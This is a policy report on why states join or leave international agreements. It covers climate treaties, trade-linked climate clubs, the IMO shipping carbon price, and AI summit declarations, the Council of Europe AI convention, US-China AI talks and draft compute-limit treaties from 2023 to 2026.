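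The study's finding on nationalism fits the US exits less well. Trump's officials defended them in openly nationalist terms, and a single order covered 66 bodies, equal to about a third of all the withdrawals in the study's data. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because some of the 66 are UN offices that have no members. Still, an exit on that scale is unlike the separate withdrawals the study examined.

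### Free riding or a domestic fight over who pays

Most theory on climate treaties assumes that governments hold back for fear that others will free ride. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that this theory is far more influential than its evidence justifies. They think that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within each country between the groups that would gain from it and those that would lose. Governments do little where opponents such as coal and oil producers are strong, but act where supporters win, whatever other countries are doing.

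They draw on quantitative data, archives and interviews with political insiders. They reason that if fear of free riding governed policy, countries would match one another's efforts and do little until a treaty restrained free riders. They find that governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and whether or not such a treaty was in force. They also argue that much of the evidence usually cited for free riding fits domestic conflict equally well. For example, a senator from a coal state may say he opposes a treaty because it exempts China, even though he would oppose it anyway to protect the mines.

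The Kyoto Protocol offers evidence for both sides. Japan and Canada ratified it without the United States, but first demanded forest credits because they feared losing industry to countries without emissions caps. Canada later withdrew after its government changed, with no change in which countries the treaty bound.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, object that standard models of free riding do not predict what Aklin and Mildenberger say they do. In the ten-country example, each country cuts one unit of pollution without any treaty, whatever the others do. This simple model therefore predicts that governments will act a little, independently of one another. They free ride by doing less than would be best for all of them.

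Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) reply in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that the evidence is still missing. The objection does defend the model, but if free riding is compatible with action and inaction, and with matching other countries or ignoring them, then a record of national policies can hardly count against the model and cannot count for it either. The most direct test would be to see whether a country that rejected an agreement would accept it once its rivals were bound too, and governments seldom provide that test.

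In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran three experiments in ten large emitting countries to see how people responded to foreign governments' climate pledges. Unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy at home, but promises to act only if others did had no such effect. This counts against the idea that conditional offers are the way to secure cooperation. The results also show that people care what other countries do, which a purely domestic explanation would not predict. However, the experiments measured public opinion, which is only indirect evidence about why governments join or leave treaties.

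Domestic politics explains the American exits better than free-riding does. The United States left the Paris Agreement under Trump, returned under Biden and left again under Trump. Between the first exit in November 2020 and the return in February 2021, neither the cost of cutting emissions nor China's behavior changed enough to explain the reversal. Leaving also saved the United States little, because the agreement's targets were not binding. A government that only wanted to benefit from other countries' emissions cuts could have stayed in, set an easy target and kept its vote, as Argentina did.

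The fight over who pays does not fully explain the exits either. ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, urged Trump to stay in Paris in 2017, though the American Energy Alliance, Pyle's group, has welcomed the exits. Pyle recalls that people inside the first Trump administration also argued for staying. The costs of climate policy cannot explain why the 2026 order also covered organizations working on cotton and women's rights. The government's broader hostility to international institutions seems to have mattered more in those cases than any dispute about energy.

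Free riding is more convincing as an explanation of why the treaties Trump left required so little. The United States, China and India all refused to let others set binding caps for them, and no government has cut emissions as far as the benefit to the whole world would justify. But both explanations can apply at once. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, describes fossil fuel producers that lobby against policies whose costs fall heavily on them. When enough governments give in, the result looks like free riding between states, even though it began with conflict within them.

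The second Trump administration also threatened governments that supported a carbon price on shipping. A free rider would not do this, because it benefits when other countries keep cutting their emissions.

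## Trade pressure for and against climate rules, 2015 to 2026

Economists have mostly studied how tariffs could bring reluctant countries into a climate agreement, but in 2025 the United States threatened tariffs to keep other countries from adopting one.

### The climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that willing countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Each member could reach that price with a tax, a trading scheme or both. Members would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

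Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon released in making them. Nordhaus thinks this would persuade few countries to join a climate agreement, because much of a country's emissions have nothing to do with its exports. The United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a duty on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal plants. A tariff on all its exports would give it a much stronger reason to join.

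He tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, using data for 2011. Each region weighs the cost of cutting its emissions, the climate damage it would avoid and the effect of the tariffs. Suppose that the club's carbon price is $25 and every other rich country has joined. The United States would then gain or lose these amounts each year:

| Tariff on outsiders | If the United States stays out | If it joins |
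| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +$7.0 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| 4% | −$8.6 billion | +$35.5 billion |

With the tariff, the United States would be $44.1 billion better off joining than staying out. But much of this comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by taxing imports from countries still outside, and that gain would disappear if they all joined.

Fifteen regions can form 32,768 different coalitions, too many to compare easily, so Nordhaus searched for stable ones by trial and error. The computer starts with any coalition and picks a random group of regions. Regions in the group that belong to the coalition leave it, and the others join. If every region in the group gains, the new coalition replaces the old one. A coalition is stable when no such switch succeeds. This test is stricter than the one in the ten-country example, where only one country moved at a time.

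Nordhaus ran the search for four carbon prices and for tariffs from zero to 10 percent. These are some of the results:

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | about 3 (unstable) |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | about 4 (unstable) |

He also started the search with the countries that had Kyoto caps. Without a tariff, their coalition fell apart every time.

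A high carbon price discourages regions from joining the club because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the price, while the cost of the tariff to an outsider does not. When many regions stay out, the tariff also costs outsiders less, since it applies only to their sales to the few members. If every region joined, a price of $50 would cut emissions by 36 percent and a price of $100 by 72 percent. The club therefore works for moderate cuts but not for the near-total cuts that governments now say they want, unless clean technology becomes much cheaper.

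### Cost, law and retaliation

One objection is that a tariff also hurts the country that imposes it, because its consumers pay more. Nordhaus replies that foreign sellers lower their prices to keep a large market, so a country can gain from a small tariff. In his model, with a carbon price of $50 and a 6 percent tariff, the lost trade costs the world $0.7 billion a year, while the club brings gains of $228 billion.

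The tariff would also appear to break trade law, which generally stops WTO members from discriminating against a country's goods because of how they are made. Nordhaus wants governments to amend the trade rules to allow the tariff and forbid outsiders to retaliate, rather than rely on an existing exception. He argues that governments have reason to agree because, in his model, every region is better off with a club that has a modest carbon price than with no club. Even regions that stay out gain more from the members' emissions cuts than they lose from a small tariff.

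The ban on retaliation is the weakest part of Nordhaus's climate club. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that countries keep their tariffs low only because they expect others to do the same, so a promise not to retaliate against a tariff is not believable. Nordhaus shows that countries outside the club would prefer it to no club, but once it exists they would do better still by retaliating. He presents the club as an extended example, not a treaty proposal, and warns that it could damage the trading system.

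### Testing the link in a laboratory

Tying trade to climate policy is risky if outsiders can retaliate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a country gains by joining the agreement only if more than half of the others have joined, and in some cases it never gains. If too few join, the members pay for emissions cuts and also fight a trade war.

They tested this on students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for real money. In each round, a student either contributed to a shared benefit or held back. The instructions did not mention trade or climate. In the unlinked game, students got the gains from trade whatever they did. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors lost their gains from trade with each other. These were a student's earnings, in tokens, when the gains from trade were high:

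| What the other four do | Unlinked: contribute | Unlinked: hold back | Linked: contribute | Linked: hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hold back | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| All contribute | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

In the unlinked game, a student always earns more by holding back. In the linked game, each does best by copying the others.

Every group played five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted four times on which game to play for the next five rounds. In some groups, a single vote was enough to impose the linked game on everyone. Other groups played it only if enough students voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. Enough meant three of the five when the gains from trade were high and four when they were low. Each version had 20 groups:

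| Gains from trade | Who could link | Groups that linked after the first vote | Contributions in those groups | Groups that linked after the last vote | Contributions in those groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Any one student | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| High | A committed majority | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Low | Any one student | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Low | A committed majority | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

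Groups that needed a committed majority to link took longer to do so, but then nearly everyone contributed. When one student could force the link, groups often failed to coordinate, and in 15 of 18 such failures they either kept failing or gave up on linking. When gains from trade were low, groups linked by a single student did not earn statistically significantly more than unlinked groups.

In one study, a majority vote without a duty to contribute worked no better than letting one student decide. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority to contribute. A treaty can provide both by setting a threshold for entry into force, as the Montreal Protocol did alongside its trade ban.

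The researchers tested only payoffs at which linking could succeed, and they say it is unknown whether trade and climate policy have such payoffs. The five students also had equal power, and none could threaten the others before the vote, whereas governments negotiating a carbon price for shipping did face such threats.

### The European Union's border charge

The EU has adopted the kind of border charge that Nordhaus expected to do little for participation. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism applies to imported iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. Since January 1, 2026, they have owed a charge on those emissions, which they pay by buying certificates, starting in 2027. Small importers are exempt.

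The EU's carbon charge on imports is meant to match what European factories pay. These factories must hold a permit for each ton they emit, but they still get many permits free, up to a benchmark based on efficient plants. Importers therefore get a similar deduction, which starts at 97.5 percent of the benchmark in 2026 and falls to zero by 2034 as the EU phases out the free permits.

Suppose making a ton of steel abroad releases 2 tons of carbon dioxide, the benchmark is 1.4 tons and a permit costs €80. In 2026 the importer deducts 1.365 tons and pays for the other 0.635, or about €51. In 2034 it would pay for both tons, or €160. The importer can also deduct any carbon price already paid where the steel was made, so a foreign government can keep some of this money at home by taxing the emissions itself.

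Several trading partners have called the charge disguised protectionism. Russia filed a WTO complaint in 2025, and India and China have objected repeatedly. At the Antalya summit in 2026, many developing countries complained that the draft pact did too little about the harm from such measures, according to Chatterjee and Kung.

Turkey is the best example of a country that moved toward carbon pricing partly because of the EU's carbon border charge. It sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, and in July 2025 it passed a climate law that provides for emissions trading. Turkish officials cited the charge as a reason, but Turkey had been preparing a carbon market for years and is a candidate for EU membership. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminum in 2025, but had planned to do so long before. Britain agreed that year to work toward linking its carbon market with the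 EU's, which would spare its exporters the charge, but it already had a carbon price.

Exporters can also reduce the charge they owe without their country changing its policy. A steel company with one clean plant and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. This fits the purpose of the charge, which is to keep production from leaving Europe, not to make other countries join an agreement.

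### A carbon price for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has 176 member states. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework that would set the first worldwide carbon price for any industry. The framework would apply to ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 percent of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

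The draft shipping rules set two limits on greenhouse gas emissions per unit of fuel energy, and both would tighten over time. A ship would pay $380 for each ton of emissions above the looser limit and $100 for each ton between the two. A ship that emitted less than the stricter limit allowed could sell its surplus to others. The payments would raise up to $15 billion a year from 2030, money that would be used to reward clean fuels and help poorer countries.

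Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) voted 63 to 16 for a draft carbon tax on global shipping. The EU's members, China, India, Brazil and Japan supported the draft, and oil producers opposed it, as Schuler (2025) reports in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. The United States had walked out of the talks.

The framework would amend MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Countries bound by MARPOL apply its rules to every ship that enters their ports, whatever flag it flies. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the success of MARPOL's earlier oil tanker standards to this power over ports. The same power meant that the United States could not protect its importers from the carbon price by staying out, because ships carrying American trade would still pay in other countries' ports. The US government therefore tried to stop the rule altogether.

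Governments met in London in October 2025 to adopt the framework. Before the meeting, the United States threatened to respond with tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). It also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Schuler writes that the United States especially targeted developing countries and those most vulnerable to climate change. The day before the vote, President Trump denounced the plan as a "Green New Scam Tax".

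On October 17 the members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to put off the decision for a year. Schuler says Singapore suggested the delay and Saudi Arabia called the vote, while The Maritime Executive says the IMO's secretariat suggested the delay. The adjournment also held up an unrelated plan to reduce air pollution from ships in the North Atlantic, according to Seas At Risk's *A year’s delay for shipping’s decarbonisation*.

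### How half the world's tonnage can defeat a rule

The framework might have failed even if its supporters had won a vote to adopt it. An amendment needs the support of two thirds of the MARPOL parties voting. It then takes effect automatically unless written objections come from a third of the parties, or from any number of parties whose combined fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. The Maritime Executive reports that supporters in London feared they would not win by a large enough margin to prevent the amendment from being defeated by objections.

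The tonnage rule counts ships by where they are registered, regardless of where their owners live or where the cargo goes. Liberia and Panama together register about a third of the world's tonnage, mostly for foreign owners, while the United States registers very little. Liberia opposed the framework before the October vote. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that the United States counted both countries among its partners by May 2026. Their combined tonnage was about two thirds of a blocking share.

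The Montreal Protocol also gave large users extra weight, but only in deciding when the treaty took effect and how to tighten it. The tonnage rule lets a few registries defeat a measure that most governments support, even if most of the cost would fall on other countries' trade.

The United States and Saudi Arabia also tried to change the procedure so that only countries that explicitly accepted the framework would count as consenting. Countries that stay silent now count as consenting too, which helps a measure that many governments favor but few would hurry to ratify.

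### Another year's delay

In the spring of 2026 the members kept the framework as the basis for talks but agreed to consider alternatives. They were due to try again to adopt it on December 4. Five days of negotiations in late November settled little, and the members kept negotiating on December 4 instead of voting.

Countries at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) talks disagreed more about money than about how to measure emissions. Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027* (2026) reports that Japan and several Middle Eastern countries wanted to let shipowners meet some of their obligations by paying for clean projects directly. China and Norway proposed more incentives for clean fuels. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States rejected any compulsory carbon price and offered a voluntary reward scheme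 that would also cover liquefied natural gas, a fossil fuel.

Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the closing session approved a weaker text, which is not yet law. According to Arab News, a diluted alternative would need approval in April 2027 before governments could adopt it that October. Since the rules take effect 16 months after adoption, they could not start before early 2029. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, said it might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

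Nine international shipping organizations called for global rules before the December talks, partly because owners were ordering ships without knowing what their emissions would cost. The shipping industry did not cause the deadlock, which counts against the idea that climate agreements fail mainly because the regulated industry blocks them, though oil producers also had a lot to lose.

### How an outsider can stop an agreement

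Threatening countries into rejecting an agreement is easier than using tariffs to build one. Nordhaus's club needs many members to agree on a carbon price and then tax outsiders together. The United States could make its threats alone, and it had to sway only a few governments. The motion to delay would have failed if five of the 57 countries that voted for it had voted against it. Adopting the framework required two thirds of the votes, so 32 opponents could have defeated the 63 countries that supported it in April.

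The threats were also well suited to pressuring small states. One country's vote has little effect on global emissions, so a government that gives way loses little of the benefit it hopes for. But a tariff or visa ban would hurt that country immediately. The United States got the delay without carrying out its threats, so nobody knows whether it would have.

It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. Governments could vote to delay the deal without rejecting it, and some had other reasons to do so. Cyprus, Greece and Malta, which have large shipping industries, had considered breaking with the rest of the EU. Others worried about the cost of imports, and the United States argued that the carbon price could raise shipping costs by more than 10 percent, according to Mishra in *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved*. The threats probably mattered most in October 2025, when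 support that had looked secure in April collapsed within days. They explain the 2026 delay less well, since by then governments that wanted a deal also disagreed about its terms.

### Which treaties work

The trade penalties in these proposals are based on the belief that treaties need enforcement. Steven Hoffman, a health lawyer and researcher at York University in Canada, and his colleagues tested this belief across many subjects in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect. They pooled the results of the 82 stronger studies.

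Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that showed promise for making these treaties more effective.

Members can readily enforce trade treaties by answering a tariff with one of their own, as the EU prepared to do in the steel dispute. This makes it hard to tell whether these treaties succeed because of their subject or because of how members enforce them.

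The review has other limits. As with Kyoto's caps, states that join a treaty may differ from the rest in ways a study can't fully correct for. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN convention on children's rights probably increased child labor, but governments might also have started counting it better after joining. Researchers have studied the effects of only a small fraction of the world's 250,000 treaties, and averaging the results for many treaties can hide a success like the Montreal Protocol.

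"Enforcement" also covers very different measures. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists fines and legal penalties alongside "naming and shaming". Evidence that enforcement in this broad sense helps is only weak evidence that tariffs do.

The review also can cover only agreements that governments concluded. Strong penalties may improve a treaty that takes effect, but they also give a powerful country more reason to block it before then. The Net-Zero Framework, whose charges would have applied to every country's trade, may never take effect and so may never appear in such a study.

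## AI declarations and talks: who signed and who stayed out, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have signed a series of declarations on AI and one binding treaty, which is not yet in force. None of these texts limits the capability of AI systems or the computing power used to train them. None would have required much of the United States, so the burden of complying does not explain why it signed some and refused others.

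### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ between countries. They also resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, which left each government to decide when to act.

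According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies the next day, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and supported working together on safety tests of new models. China was not in this group, but its absence does not show that it refused, because Britain had reserved some sessions for like-minded countries.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work toward common thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the summit's firmest promise. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company would set its own thresholds, and no government promised to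 enforce them.

France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and shifted its focus. The final statement dealt mainly with access to AI, its effects on jobs and its energy use. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Some critics suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, but the British government denied this.

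India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The text favored wider access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser and the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration did not conflict with that position because it created no authority over anyone.

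| Text | Governments | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed |

Free riding cannot explain these refusals, because signing imposed no burden that a government could have avoided by staying out. The signatures are better evidence of which wording each government wanted to endorse. The American position changed with the presidency between the Seoul and Paris AI summits, as it had on the Paris climate agreement.

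### The Council of Europe's convention

The only binding treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel also helped draft it. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

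These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can apply the treaty's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. This was a compromise, since the United States had wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector unless a state chose otherwise. Norway has chosen to apply the main chapters to companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

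The treaty has three exemptions:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security.
- **Defense.** Matters of national defense are outside the treaty altogether.
- **Research and development.** The treaty does not cover AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

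*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the first of these a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong, because security work is still expected to respect international law, including human rights law. The post also warns that unclear duties on companies are a serious weakness because companies develop so much of the technology. For frontier AI, the research exemption matters most. A developer could train a model of any size without coming under the treaty, as long as it did not release the model or test it in a way that threatened people's rights.

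Enforcement is light. Each party must report on what it has done within two years of joining and at intervals after that, and set up its own independent oversight body. Parties settle disputes by negotiation. Unlike the parties to the ozone treaty, they cannot tighten the treaty by a vote, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. China took no part in the drafting, so it can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

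The Council of Europe's AI convention will enter into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, which both signed on the first day, September 5, 2024. The EU ratified on May 15, 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but it doesn't count toward the three because it is not a member. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on October 28, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026).

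By late November the treaty had no further ratifications and was not in force. It needed three more, including at least two from member states. Because of a built-in delay, it would not have taken effect until April 2027 even if all three had arrived in December 2026.

Any five signatories could meet this very low threshold if three were member states, and those three could be San Marino, Andorra and Liechtenstein. The threshold therefore doesn't ensure that the parties include a major AI developer. No country has a veto, unlike in the test-ban treaty, so a few powerful states holding out can't explain the slow progress more than two years after the signing ceremony. Most signatories haven't finished, or haven't started, the domestic steps they need to take.

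### The UN's two bodies and China's organization

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Each year the panel's 40 experts summarize the evidence on AI's risks, benefits and effects, without recommending particular policies. The dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI.

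The agreement broke down over the panel's membership. In February 2026, 117 countries, including China, Russia and many American allies, voted to appoint the 40 experts, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers. The Assembly could easily outvote the United States because the resolution required nothing of the United States, but a majority would have no way to make it accept a limit on American developers.

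In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share its experience and products with other countries, especially developing ones (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

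Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela to the list, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, so the list cannot include the United States, Britain or any EU member. The agreement's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. They do not include restricting its development. Most of the founders have no frontier developers and probably joined for access to Chinese technology and a voice in setting rules. The organization may give China a bloc of supporters in later negotiations, but a limit on frontier AI would depend far more on China than on the other 28 members.

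### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When President Biden and Xi Jinping met that November, they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Under Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped lead the talks. In May 2026, as the United States and China discussed safeguards for the most powerful models, he said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to start from American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". This made a shared limit unlikely, since China had no obvious reason to accept rules its rival had written while in the lead.

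Trump and Xi reached a modest agreement on AI at their Washington summit in September. The White House, which now calls AI "super intelligence", announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement still used the term "AI" and called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

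*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security before the summit, but the White House fact sheet does not define which incidents qualify.

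Some people have compared the channel to the telephone and teletype links of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. Rivals can agree on a hotline more easily than on an arms limit because each wants its warnings to reach the other and neither has to give up a weapon. But a hotline is useful only if someone answers it, and in February 2023 China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

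### An understanding with no text

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human.

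These versions would have very different effects. If a general orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets, the last version permits this because a human launched the operation. The first might forbid it, because the drones make military decisions without a human. A written text would normally settle the question, but the governments did not include the understanding in any written statement after the meeting, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

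China has not described the understanding in the same terms. According to its state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's account and does not mention weapons or military decisions. It also describes what Xi proposed, not what the two leaders agreed. The best evidence for a specific military commitment therefore comes from one American official, who had an interest in presenting the trip as a success.

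Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, the United States might not need to change much. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, already required autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The understanding could matter more for China. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. All of Bessent's versions would still allow a person to approve every recommendation within seconds.

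Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. That competition continued throughout the talks. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad.

### Positions on slowing down

Trump has opposed limits on AI development at home and abroad. His January 2025 executive order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Soon after the September summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he told other Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said AI had "some bad elements" and that "we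 have to watch it".

Stan reports that Kratsios set the same limit on the talks with China, welcoming dialogue but saying it must not "drift toward global governance". According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

Some members of Congress disagree with the administration's position. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the Democrats who promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement, called in November for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But as with climate policy, Congress can do little without the president.

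China speaks more favorably of international rules, but it has not endorsed a slowdown either. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports safety testing and a role for the UN. It also opposes using technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back other countries, an objection aimed at American chip controls. The Chinese cabinet's AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets a goal of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Those goals concern how widely people use AI, not the size of training runs, so China could in principle pursue them under a compute ceiling. The Chinese and American governments both want AI to be safe and under human control, but neither offers in these texts to slow down if the other does.

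### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, four days after announcing the agreement with China, Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and covers no Chinese company. Because it is not an agreement between states, no foreign government would have grounds to complain if a signatory abandoned it, and a later president could drop it without giving notice. Like the companies' promises in Seoul, it might change how developers behave, and audits could give the American government information it would need to carry out a future treaty. But it gives China no assurance about what American companies will do.

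### What a signatory would do differently

The summit declarations have mainly produced information. After the Bletchley summit, a large international group of scientists led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio began to publish reports on the safety of advanced AI. Governments including China's nominated experts to contribute. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test frontier models, but they announced them at about the time of the summit, so the declaration cannot have been the reason.

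The Council of Europe's convention will probably change little in the EU, its largest ratifier. In its declaration to the treaty's depositary, the EU said it would apply the rules to companies through its AI Act, which it had passed in June 2024, before signing the treaty. Bosnia and Herzegovina may have to do more, such as creating an oversight body with the expertise to judge AI systems. The treaty therefore requires more change from countries that have few AI developers than from those that already regulate them. If the United States ratified, it would have to adopt some new safeguards for its public agencies, but it could keep its defense work and the training of new models outside the treaty.

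The incident channel could matter in a crisis if it helped one government convince the other that an AI system's attack was an accident. Neither government would have to change how it develops AI.

Governments sometimes start with a shallow agreement and deepen it later, as they did on ozone. When they adopted the ozone convention in 1985, they also asked the UN's environment agency to continue work on a protocol limiting CFCs. The Council of Europe's AI treaty allows for further agreements on specific issues, but governments have not used any of the AI texts to begin negotiations on a limit.

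## Drafts of binding limits on AI development and computing power, 2023 to 2026

The existing drafts of a limit on AI development come from researchers and advocacy groups, not governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. The treaty would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI systems.

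### How much training the drafts allow

The treaty by Scher and colleagues divides new training runs into three groups by the number of operations they use:

- **Above 10²⁴**, nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, developers must first show their code and data to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing.
- **Below 10²²**, developers need no permission.

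One draft agreement would prohibit anyone from using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Developers cannot recall the many powerful models they have already released, but large modifications take enough chips for inspectors to notice. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology.

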